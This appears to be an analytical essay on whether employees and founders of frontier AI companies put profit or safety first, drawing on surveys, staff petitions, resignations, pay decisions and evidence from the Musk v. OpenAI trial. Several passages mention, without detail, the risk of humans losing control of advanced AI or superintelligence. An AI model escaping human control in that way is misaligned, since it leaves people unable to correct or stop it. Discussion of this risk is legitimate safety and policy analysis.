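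Another experiment varied the wording of the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good", which people rated on a four-point scale. Entrepreneurs' agreement was 0.28 points higher when the statement named the technology industry instead of business in general. Among Democratic donors, most of whom had less to gain, it was 0.46 points higher.

This result is less clear when the comparison is with banks. Entrepreneurs were 0.78 points more hostile to regulating technology than to regulating banks, compared with 0.39 points for ordinary Democrats. Self-interest could explain the entrepreneurs' larger gap, but Democratic donors also had a gap of 0.78, so people can have a gap this large without owning a technology company.

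The researchers also surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% wanted to tax the wealthy without tightly regulating business, almost the same share as among entrepreneurs, compared with 39% of biology students. Many entrepreneurs may therefore have held these views before they had a company to protect, although a computer science student can already be thinking about future wealth. The computer science students agreed with other Democrats about labour unions, which students had little experience of, so running a company may turn people against unions.

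Together, the tests make it likely that most entrepreneurs would dislike regulation even if they gained nothing from opposing it. Broockman and colleagues don't claim that financial interests have no effect. An AI executive who opposes a safety law could be protecting his profits, acting on a belief in free markets, or both, and his position alone doesn't show which. The study measured political opinions and didn't ask anyone to choose between revenue and preventing serious harm.

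### Tweets by the richest people in tech

Billionaires are much harder to survey. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, tried to contact all 100 people on Forbes magazine's 2017 list of the richest people in tech, and only one gave them an interview. They studied public writing instead. Thirty of the 100 had verified English-language Twitter accounts, and the researchers collected 49,790 of their tweets, along with the same number from a random sample of American users. They also studied the websites of 60 charitable foundations and letters from 17 of the billionaires who had promised to give away at least half their wealth.

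Brockmann and colleagues counted tweets containing words connected with merit, and found 4,633 from the billionaires and 2,267 from ordinary users. They conclude that the tech elite is unusually meritocratic, meaning that it thinks success should depend on talent and effort. But their list of merit words includes "great", "value", "plus" and "edge", and they didn't account for context, so a tweet such as "Great to see our new laptop in stores" would count as a statement about merit. "New" and "great" were the two words the billionaires used most, so some of the difference may come from advertising.

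The tech billionaires often promised to make the world a better place, but so did very rich people from other industries. The writer Anand Giridharadas argues that such people want to improve the world only as long as it doesn't threaten their privileges, which is close to the profit-only view. Brockmann and colleagues call this "too crude" and say they found real devotion to good causes.

Word counts can't settle that disagreement, because a sincere billionaire and a hypocritical one would both write that they want to help. Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge that public relations staff may have written some of the tweets, but argue that such staff would presumably express their clients' views. The staff might equally express the views their clients want the public to hear. The study is therefore good evidence of how tech billionaires present themselves, but weak evidence of what they want.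 Its coverage is also uneven, because China blocks Twitter and most of the older hardware entrepreneurs didn't use it.

### Tech workers and their bosses

Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling compared the political values of American tech workers with those of employees in other sectors. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling says that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal. He also says that tech workers had the strongest anti-establishment values of any sector, by which he means a distaste for established authority and the ruling class.

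These values were tied to profession rather than employer, so a programmer at a bank would tend to share them, while a salesperson at Google might not. Selling isn't sure where the values come from, but suggests university education and early involvement in online culture as possible causes.

Tech leaders were less conservative than leaders in other sectors. But their employees were so liberal that the political gap between the two groups was the fourth largest of 18 sectors. Selling thinks this gap may help explain why tech companies have so many protests and whistleblowers. He also thinks companies have to take some account of their workers' values, because highly skilled employees are hard to ignore.

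This matters for AI companies because a survey of staff could mislead us about the people in charge, and a survey of leaders could mislead us about staff. Left-liberal values also aren't the same as concern about AI safety. A programmer may support higher taxes and environmental laws and still think fears of human extinction from AI are silly. Hostility to authority could make him distrust his managers, or the regulators who want to inspect the company's work.

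### What has changed since these studies

Broockman and colleagues drew their sample from people who led companies in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Brockmann and colleagues collected the tweets they studied in 2018 and 2019, before any company had released a chatbot like ChatGPT. Neither study can describe the founders of today's frontier AI companies as a group.

Silicon Valley's politics have shifted too. The journalist Jasmine Sun, talking to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described a "tech right" that includes the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. But famous investors can change sides without most entrepreneurs following them, so this doesn't show how the 603 would vote today.

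The survey questions are also out of date. In 2017, the researchers asked about taxis, drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Today Dario Amodei supports some laws on frontier AI that Sacks opposes, and both men have made money from technology. Knowing that someone generally dislikes regulation no longer helps much in predicting whether they want rules for the most capable models.

### How dangerous AI researchers think AI is

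Surveys of AI researchers are closer to the subject, although most are about risk. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

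Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The researchers' answers evidently depended on the wording, so both figures should be treated as rough. They still show that concern about extinction was common in the field before the current race between companies. But the survey covered machine learning researchers in general, and the later one that Alexander cites was mostly of academics, so neither measures what a typical employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind thinks.

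Even a survey limited to those employees wouldn't reveal their motives if it asked only about risk. Suppose two researchers see a 10% chance of disaster. One takes a pay cut to work on safety. The other joins whichever company pays best, because he thinks he can't affect the outcome and would like to be rich if things go well. A third researcher, who thinks the risk is close to zero, might not care about money at all and still oppose delaying a model, because she thinks the delay would make nobody safer.

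Comparing company researchers with academics would give only weak evidence about motives. If the company researchers saw less danger in AI, the reason could be that money affected their judgement, that people who worry about AI refused to work at the companies, or that the company researchers know more about the models.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, but the questions were about AI's effects on work and the economy. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the employees' answers with those of American adults. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes its method and adds some of the figures below.

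| | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% for workers |
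| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Anthropic polled its staff from August 9 to 12, 2026, and 1,334 people from all departments answered, about a quarter of its 5,300 employees. It didn't weight the answers, so if engineers were more likely than lawyers to respond, the results lean towards engineers' views. The public sample of 10,980 came from an online panel that people choose to join. Members of the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question.

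None of this measures motives, but the expectations could affect them, and could affect different people differently. An employee who thinks AI will be able to do most of her job by 2030 has a reason to earn as much as possible before then. If she also thinks AI will soon make major scientific discoveries, she has a reason to hurry so that patients benefit sooner. She also has a reason to be careful, because a careless release of models that powerful could do enormous harm.

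Sacher and colleagues found that AI company staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about as strong among staff as among the public. This is mild evidence against self-deception, because people who own shares in an AI company might be expected to play down the harm it could do. But unemployment is a different problem from safety, and staff may be less frank with themselves about harm that their own mistakes could cause.

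### Why researchers build something they fear

Sun's interviews come closest to addressing motive. She spoke with researchers from frontier AI companies individually, for about an hour each, about what they thought AI would do to the world. Some were friends, others acquaintances or strangers, and all spoke off the record. She also asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left for people like that.

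She told 80,000 Hours that it is also "not an uncommon belief" among researchers that AI has about a 10% chance of killing everybody, so she asked them why they were building it.

She says the more common answer was hope. Many researchers think that if AI goes well, it will cure diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from work they dislike. They accept the risks and disruption for the sake of these benefits. Others thought that somebody would build the technology whatever they did, and that they could at least help make it safer.

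Some of them also wanted money to avoid joining what people in Silicon Valley jokingly call the "permanent underclass", those who will have no way to get ahead once AI does most of the work. Sun says that few believe in it literally, but many young workers told her they had looked for jobs at AI companies because they were afraid of ending up in it. Shares in a leading company seemed to be the way out. A friend of hers who was studying for a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley said about half of her year had decided to finish early and take such jobs.

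This financial motive is closer to fear than to greed, but it could be just as dangerous when motives conflict. A researcher who thinks her children's future depends on her shares may be less willing to risk those shares than someone who only wants a bigger house.

A smaller group didn't care whether humans stayed in control. One influential person told Sun he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to people next year. Such a person might take great risks with a model without any interest in profit.

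People who answer anonymously have less reason to flatter their employer, but a researcher who puts profit first could still claim to be working for humanity, and might even believe it. Someone who admits to wanting money is more convincing, unless he is trying to sound tough. When Qureshi asked Sun whether some of the more extreme talk was just posturing, she agreed that was a fair concern, but she took the talk seriously because she had seen people change careers over it.

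We can't tell from Sun's interviews how common each motive is, because her friends and acquaintances aren't a random sample and researchers who avoid journalists may think differently. Her statement that hope is the more common answer is an impression from those conversations.

She argues that personal beliefs matter a great deal in AI because so few people can build the most capable models. One of her examples is DeepMind, which had no product or business plan when it first looked for money. Citing Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, she says the investor Luke Nosek backed it because he believed in the technology, while many other investors thought the idea was crazy. As a venture capitalist, Nosek could also have expected to profit from it.

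### What staff told a government contractor

In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). It published some of the employees' worries without naming the people or their companies.

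One employee described what the report called a "lax approach to safety", caused by the company's wish not to slow down. Another thought their company couldn't contain a highly capable AI, even though the company expected to build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices judged that it was gaming its safety tests. Many of those who spoke to Gladstone feared they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

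These reports are valuable because they come from people who worked near the managers they describe. But managers can want to move fast for reasons other than profit. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that "the incentives for management" worried some staff greatly, though this is still the staff's view of why their managers acted.

Gladstone also didn't seek out typical employees, and it probably heard more from worried people than from contented ones. Harris said his company had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe. The 200 experts included many people from outside the companies, so their answers can't show what share of staff were worried.

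The findings are also old. Anthropic alone now has about seven times as many employees as OpenAI had in late 2023, so most of these companies' current employees probably joined after Gladstone did its interviews.

### The missing survey of staff motives

There appears to be no representative survey of why people work at frontier AI companies or what they would do in a conflict case. The closest is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. AIWI designed the survey with Coventry University and invited staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft's AI division, OpenAI and xAI to take part. It was still looking for respondents in June 2026. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

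The main part of the survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, how companies evaluate those concerns, where staff can report them and what stops people from speaking up. The results could show whether safety concerns reach managers, but not how many employees put profit first.

Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. An employee who has seen something alarming has more reason to spend 15 minutes on a whistleblowing survey than one who hasn't. Since respondents are anonymous, AIWI plans to check that they are genuine by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer and removing people whose answers conflict.

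Anonymity matters because people may fear for their jobs. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* mentions anonymous surveys indicating that AI employees fear retaliation. AIWI says it collects no metadata, such as when and where somebody filled in the form, but it also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch fake respondents. A nervous employee who noticed both statements might decide not to take part.

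An AI company could reach far more of its staff, as Anthropic did in four days. But employees might not tell their employer that they would accept an unsafe release for money, and missing responses would leave the true share very uncertain. If 20% of Anthropic's 1,334 respondents had said they would accept one, that would be 267 people, or 5% of the workforce. If everyone who didn't respond would also accept one, the true share would be 80%.

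An independent researcher could narrow that range by choosing employees at random from full staff lists and following up with those who didn't reply. The companies would have to provide the lists.

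## What staff sign, give up and leave over

Without a good survey, the next best evidence about staff is what they do. Economists call the preferences shown by people's choices, rather than their words, revealed preferences. More than a thousand AI employees have signed petitions, some have resigned over safety, and many have passed up money. These actions suggest motives other than money if someone who cared only about money would not have done the same.

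### A petition to make slowing down possible

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement to the US government. They wrote that the companies may soon automate AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technology and rules.

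The signers wanted the option of a pause later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

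The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Andrew Trask looked up the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn that evening, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced his figures. Dividing the signatures by those headcounts gives these shares:

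| Company | Signatures on the first day | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Unknown |

The headcounts are rough. LinkedIn showed more people at Anthropic in July than the 5,300 the company had at the end of September, probably because some profiles were out of date. With 5,300 employees, the share would be 10.1%. Some of Google's 191 signers worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so the share of DeepMind's own staff who signed must be lower than 1.9%, unless LinkedIn's headcount was too high. Meta's 62 signers are well under 1% of its tens of thousands of employees, but most of those employees don't build AI models. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

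Senior people were much more likely to sign the petition. At least four of the seven founders who control Anthropic did, compared with about a tenth of the company's staff.

### What the signatures can't measure

If the signers meant it, the share of staff who support the petition is at least as large as the share who signed, but signing doesn't show that someone would choose safety over profit. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, signed even though he thinks that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, because he prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "conflicted" and said he was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

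The people who didn't sign can't be counted as profit-first either. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), so at least 190 people signed in the five days after the first day. Their values presumably hadn't changed that week. Some may have been on holiday, and others may have wanted to see who else signed.

People can also refuse to sign because they think a petition is too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He compared them to engineers who know a bridge might collapse but begin by saying it could make commutes much better. Soares doesn't work for an AI company, but an employee who agreed with him might have declined to sign for the same reason. Mowshowitz thinks the mild wording was a good choice because it attracted so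 many signers. The mild wording also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer would give up.

Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 600 would put safety ahead of profit, and 90 of them sign a petition. At the second, 100 would put safety first, and 90 of them sign. If six other employees sign at each company, both have 96 signatures, about the same proportion of staff as at Anthropic on the first day. Someone who saw only the signatures couldn't tell whether 60% of the staff would put safety first or 10%.

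### When the boss has signed too

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI risked very little by signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies officially endorsed the petition on the day it came out. An Anthropic engineer who added her name was publicly agreeing with her chief executive. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, Axios reported. An ambitious employee with no interest in safety might have signed to please the boss.

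She might also have thought a joint slowdown would be good for her shares, since no company would lose customers to the others and those already ahead would probably stay there. A company that slowed down alone could lose both its customers and its lead. Three months later, in the filing for its public listing, Anthropic treated pacing as something for the whole industry, and Mowshowitz concluded that the company won't slow down alone.

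Endorsing the petition didn't commit a company to anything either. That month OpenAI also signed a letter, organised by Microsoft, defending open models that anyone can download. Those models would make an international slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall them. A company can support both causes, but it might have chosen between them if endorsing them had meant giving something up.

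Neither Stan nor Mowshowitz mentions an endorsement from Google or Meta, so employees there may have taken a slightly greater risk. The anonymous signers, nearly a quarter of the total, evidently saw some risk in giving their names, and they gave up any credit they might have got for signing.

Seventy people left public comments on the first day, and a few of these were riskier than a signature. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety across the industry gets brief attention "before it's right back to the race again". Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, thought that competition pushed all the companies to do as little work as possible on catastrophic risks. A person who cared only about money would have little reason to write any of this under their own name.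 But the 70 commenters were only 6% of those who signed, and most of them criticised no one in particular.

### Two earlier letters

In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter that threatened a mass move to Microsoft and helped bring Altman back. They made up over 90% of the staff, a far larger share than signed Pacing the Frontier at any company.

An employee motivated by money would almost certainly have signed. OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Signing would protect their money if the threat worked, and they had little to lose if it failed, because Microsoft had offered to match the pay of anyone who left.

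Staff could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or under pressure from teammates, and not everyone had much money at stake in the sale. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, so at least half of the staff had been there less than a year.

When nearly everyone signs, we can learn almost nothing about a person from their signature. The few employees who did not sign would be more interesting to study, although some of them may have missed the chance because they were asleep or on leave.

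*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was a much smaller effort, signed by more than a dozen current and former employees of major AI companies (Rodríguez, 2024). The signers wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures weren't enough to change this. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wanted companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

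Some signatories stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The letter accused their employers of withholding information from the public, and the employers didn't endorse it. Anyone who wanted a long and well-paid career in the industry had good reason not to sign, so these signatures are better evidence of concern about safety than those from 2023 or 2026. Former employees had less to fear than current ones, but they might still have wanted another job in AI.

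OpenAI replied that safe and reliable systems were critical to its business, and that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its products. Its business may depend on avoiding faults that bother customers. The signers, though, were worried about risks that customers might never notice, and about what a company would do if reporting those risks were bad for business.

A dozen people out of several thousand is a tiny share, but few people sign a letter that could end their careers, even when they agree with it, so the letter is no basis for estimating how many of the signers' colleagues shared their concerns.

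### People who quit

Several researchers have publicly resigned from AI companies over safety since 2024, mostly from OpenAI. There doesn't seem to be a complete count, and any count of public resignations would miss people who left quietly. It might also include some who mentioned safety when they left but had other reasons for going.

Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on how to control superhuman AI, left the company in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed Pacing the Frontier. His complaint is useful evidence about OpenAI, but his move to a rival that would soon be worth far more doesn't prove he gave up any money.

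When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, so he kept them. His refusal is still just as strong as evidence about his motives, because he expected to lose the money when he made the decision.

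Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best-known recent case. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post that drew more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. That would have been in early November, shortly before the company's record listing.

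He didn't say how much the shares were worth, and he may have had savings or OpenAI shares that made it easier to leave. Even so, a researcher who cared only about money would surely have waited two months and posted the same warning afterwards. It would have been strange to give up shares in one of the world's most valuable companies in the hope that fame would lead to a book or a speaking career.

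Coxon's account of his colleagues doesn't fit the profit-only view. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He had no shares left to protect and could have called his former colleagues greedy, but he described them as sincere people whose reasoning could get everyone killed.

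PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes similar concerns inside and outside the industry. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. Even with good safeguards, the company could still have been moving too fast.

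### People who stayed

Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed some of Coxon's claims without resigning. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

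If Marks is right about seniority, that would help explain why so many of Anthropic's founders signed the petition. It would also be a reason to doubt that worried leaders will make a company slow down.

Hubinger and Marks criticised their employer's prospects about ten weeks before it listed its shares. It's hard to see how a company would gain from having its own expert say it has no plan, though someone who thinks frightening claims attract investors could call this good marketing.

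Staying at an AI company is weak evidence of greed, because few people resign in public, whatever their motives. Suppose that in a given year, one in 100 researchers who put safety first would quit as Coxon did, compared with one in 10,000 of those who put profit first. Quitting this way would then multiply the odds that a researcher puts safety first by 100, while staying would multiply them by about 0.99, which barely changes them. From ten such resignations, we could conclude that ten people almost certainly cared about more than money, but we would learn very little about the staff who stayed.

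Resignations leave a company with fewer worried people, but they may also change the minds of those who stay. Coxon urged other researchers to ask whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and his post gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to say in public what they already believed. It may have had the opposite effect on others, if they decided that a colleague who quits has given up his influence. Nobody appears to have surveyed staff before and after a resignation like this, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

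### What a mission is worth in salary

Resigning is rare, but everyone who takes a job has to weigh the pay against other things. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to find out whether biologists would accept lower pay from a company that let them publish their own research.

Stern compared several job offers made to the same scientist. Comparing the salaries of different scientists could mislead, because the best ones tend to get both more money and more freedom. Companies that let scientists do and publish their own research offered roughly a quarter less, so scientists who took those offers gave up part of their salary for that freedom.

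The same method could work for AI researchers. Suppose a researcher is offered $800,000 a year by a company she considers careless and $500,000 by one she considers careful. If she takes the second offer, something about that job is worth at least $300,000 a year to her. Her choice would show that this was safety only if the two jobs were the same in every other way, including the colleagues, the research and the likely value of the shares. Real job offers are rarely that similar, but someone who collected enough of them could estimate how much each difference matters.

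Stern's biologists accepted lower pay in exchange for freedom and reputation, so even a large pay cut can have little to do with protecting anyone. A company that cares only about profit can also benefit from its workers' ideals. If people will work for less at a company with a reputation for safety, that company saves money on salaries.

### Turning down Meta

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire AI researchers from its rivals, reportedly offering pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Several people left OpenAI for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, now the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab. Dario Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had refused Meta's offers and that he wouldn't raise individual salaries to compete.

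Anthropic staff who refused Meta may have given up less than it seems, because their shares rose in value. Investors valued Anthropic at about $62 billion in the spring of 2025 and around $1 trillion at the end of November 2026. An employee who had $5 million in shares and stayed could now have tens of millions, even after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued. She couldn't have known this would happen, but if she expected anything like it, refusing Meta may have been the profitable choice. She may also have doubted that Meta would succeed, or not wanted to move.

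Someone who turned down $100 million when her own shares were worth $1 million would have given better evidence. Researchers would need both figures, and what she expected her shares to be worth, to tell how much she was giving up.

Accepting an offer doesn't prove greed either. Zhao signed Pacing the Frontier a year later and wrote that AI was progressing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for". He may have moved for the money, for the chance to run a laboratory, or because he thought he could make Meta more careful.

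Retention rates have the same weakness. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's higher rate could reflect loyalty to its mission, but people also have a strong financial reason to stay at a company whose shares are rising quickly. That incentive, which Coxon had to ignore, is particularly strong for employees who would lose unvested shares by leaving.

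Early in 2026, investors offered to buy shares from Anthropic's staff at a price that valued the company at $350 billion. The investors had up to $6 billion to spend, but SightsIn Plus reports that they couldn't spend it all because employees were unwilling to sell. The price did rise afterwards, and anyone who expected that had a financial reason to keep their shares. The refusal to sell therefore shows confidence in the company, but not necessarily devotion to its mission.

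### Promising to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Each founder's shares were worth roughly $14 billion at the price investors paid in the spring of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The founders' promise costs them nothing until they transfer shares. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares, worth about $270 million at that price, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money committed to charity. He no longer owns the shares but can still vote them. The donation is about 2% of what he would have to give away to keep his promise. It will take years to find out whether founders who donate shares before a listing have made a sensible start or only a small down payment.

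The company has also set aside 5% of its shares, worth about $50 billion at the spring price, for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. This reduces every other owner's stake. One wouldn't expect that from a business trying to make its shareholders as rich as possible, unless its leaders thought the goodwill was worth even more.

It would be unusual for someone who only wanted to be rich to promise to give away 80% of their wealth. But this is easier for a billionaire founder than for most people, because he would still have more money than he could comfortably spend. If he mainly wants admiration, or a say in how the world uses his money, giving it away may be the best use for it.

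Even a founder who keeps his promise in full could put profit first. Suppose releasing a risky model would make his shares worth $1 billion more. If he keeps 20%, he gains $200 million and his charities get $800 million, which could pay for many vaccines, so his generosity makes the release more tempting. The pledge is good evidence that the founders don't want all the money for themselves, but it doesn't show what they would do if safety reduced the amount they had to give.

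### An interview question with a right answer

Everyone who applies for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares became worthless. Interviewers don't use a fixed script, so some applicants remember a gentler question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question hadn't always been part of the process, but applicants were describing it online by 2025.

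The right answer is easy to guess. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at top AI companies, and the founder of one coaching business said this could raise a person's salary by $200,000. An applicant motivated by money has good reason to practise sounding indifferent to it, and coaches can help with this now that the question is public.

Suppose half of applicants put profit first, and 80% of them give the answer Anthropic wants, compared with 95% of those who put safety first. Profit-first applicants would then make up about 46% of those who pass, only slightly less than before. The question may also discourage some people from applying, but Axios found no figures on that. Amodei's doubts about why newer employees are joining suggest that he doesn't think the interview catches every profit-first applicant.

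Interviewers learn less from the question than they could, because applicants have a financial incentive to give the answer the company wants. The most believable answers therefore come from people who fail. One applicant wrote anonymously on Blind, a website where workers discuss their employers, that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the shares went to zero. They wanted to do good and be ethical while building a business that could last. The applicant thought the interviewer didn't like that answer.

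## Private documents and sworn testimony about why leaders acted

Chief executives adapt what they say to suit reporters and investors. A lawsuit can force leaders to hand over what they wrote in private and to answer questions about it under oath. The fullest record of this kind comes from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

### Why private words weigh more

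A founder who wants to get rich would write much the same press release as one who wants to protect humanity. Their diaries would probably differ, because a diary has no readers to impress. Sworn testimony is useful because a witness who lies can go to prison, and opposing lawyers can confront him with his old emails. But it works better for facts that somebody can check, such as who owned which shares, than for motives, because nobody can prove what a witness wanted nine years ago.

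Private messages aren't always candid either, because people may tailor them to the recipient. In September 2017, Sam Altman wrote to Musk, one of OpenAI's largest donors, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In February 2022, he shared plans with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control". Both messages appear in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial. Altman could have changed his mind in between, but each message also suited its recipient.

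People sometimes pose even when writing only for themselves, or use a notebook to try out ideas they reject the next day. In a lawsuit, lawyers choose most of the passages that the public sees.

### What Musk alleged

OpenAI's founders, including Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, agreed that nobody would run it for private gain and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk gave about $38 million. He sued in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while planning to make money from it, and that Microsoft had helped them.

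At Musk's request, the judge cut the case from 26 claims to two just before the trial, according to Fortune (2026). The two were breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a particular charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and OpenAI turned back into a nonprofit.

OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company until he learned that he couldn't control it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor of xAI.

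### What the founders wrote in 2017

By 2017 the founders believed that building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would take far more capital than they could raise from donors. OpenAI says they realised early that year that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Their emails from the time show this worry, so OpenAI didn't invent it for the trial. They discussed setting up a "b-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation, while Musk proposed funding OpenAI by attaching it to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow".

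Brockman kept private notes during these talks, and Musk's lawyers obtained them. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quoted others that came out at the trial. The table matches some of the founders' words to the motive they seem to fit best.

| Words | Whose | Motive they fit best | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
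| "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | Brockman, September | Profit | FindLaw |
| "it would be nice to be making the billions" | Brockman, November | Profit | FindLaw |
| Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics" | Brockman, September | Power and profit | FindLaw |
| Whether to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI" | Brockman | Mission or power | Big Technology |
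| "we prefer the non-profit to tesla" | Brockman, November | Mission or independence | OpenAI |
| "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" | Sutskever, on a call in September | Mission | OpenAI |
| "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground" | Musk, on the same call | Mission or image | OpenAI |

Sutskever's "ex risk" means existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Musk's remark is the hardest to classify, because people who believe in a cause and people who only want to look good both value the moral high ground. A few months later, Brockman told Musk that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool".

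### The billion dollars

The cost of computing explains why OpenAI needed investors, but it doesn't show what the founders wanted for themselves. A founder who cared only about the mission and one who cared only about money would both want a for-profit company, the first to pay for computers and the second to own shares. OpenAI's leaders could truthfully say they needed money for computing while also wanting the shares.

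Brockman's question about $1 billion was about his own wealth. He testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reports. He had put no money into the for-profit company. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Brockman had given back the other $29 billion of his roughly $30 billion stake. Brockman eventually conceded that he hadn't, though the stake itself doesn't show why he acted.

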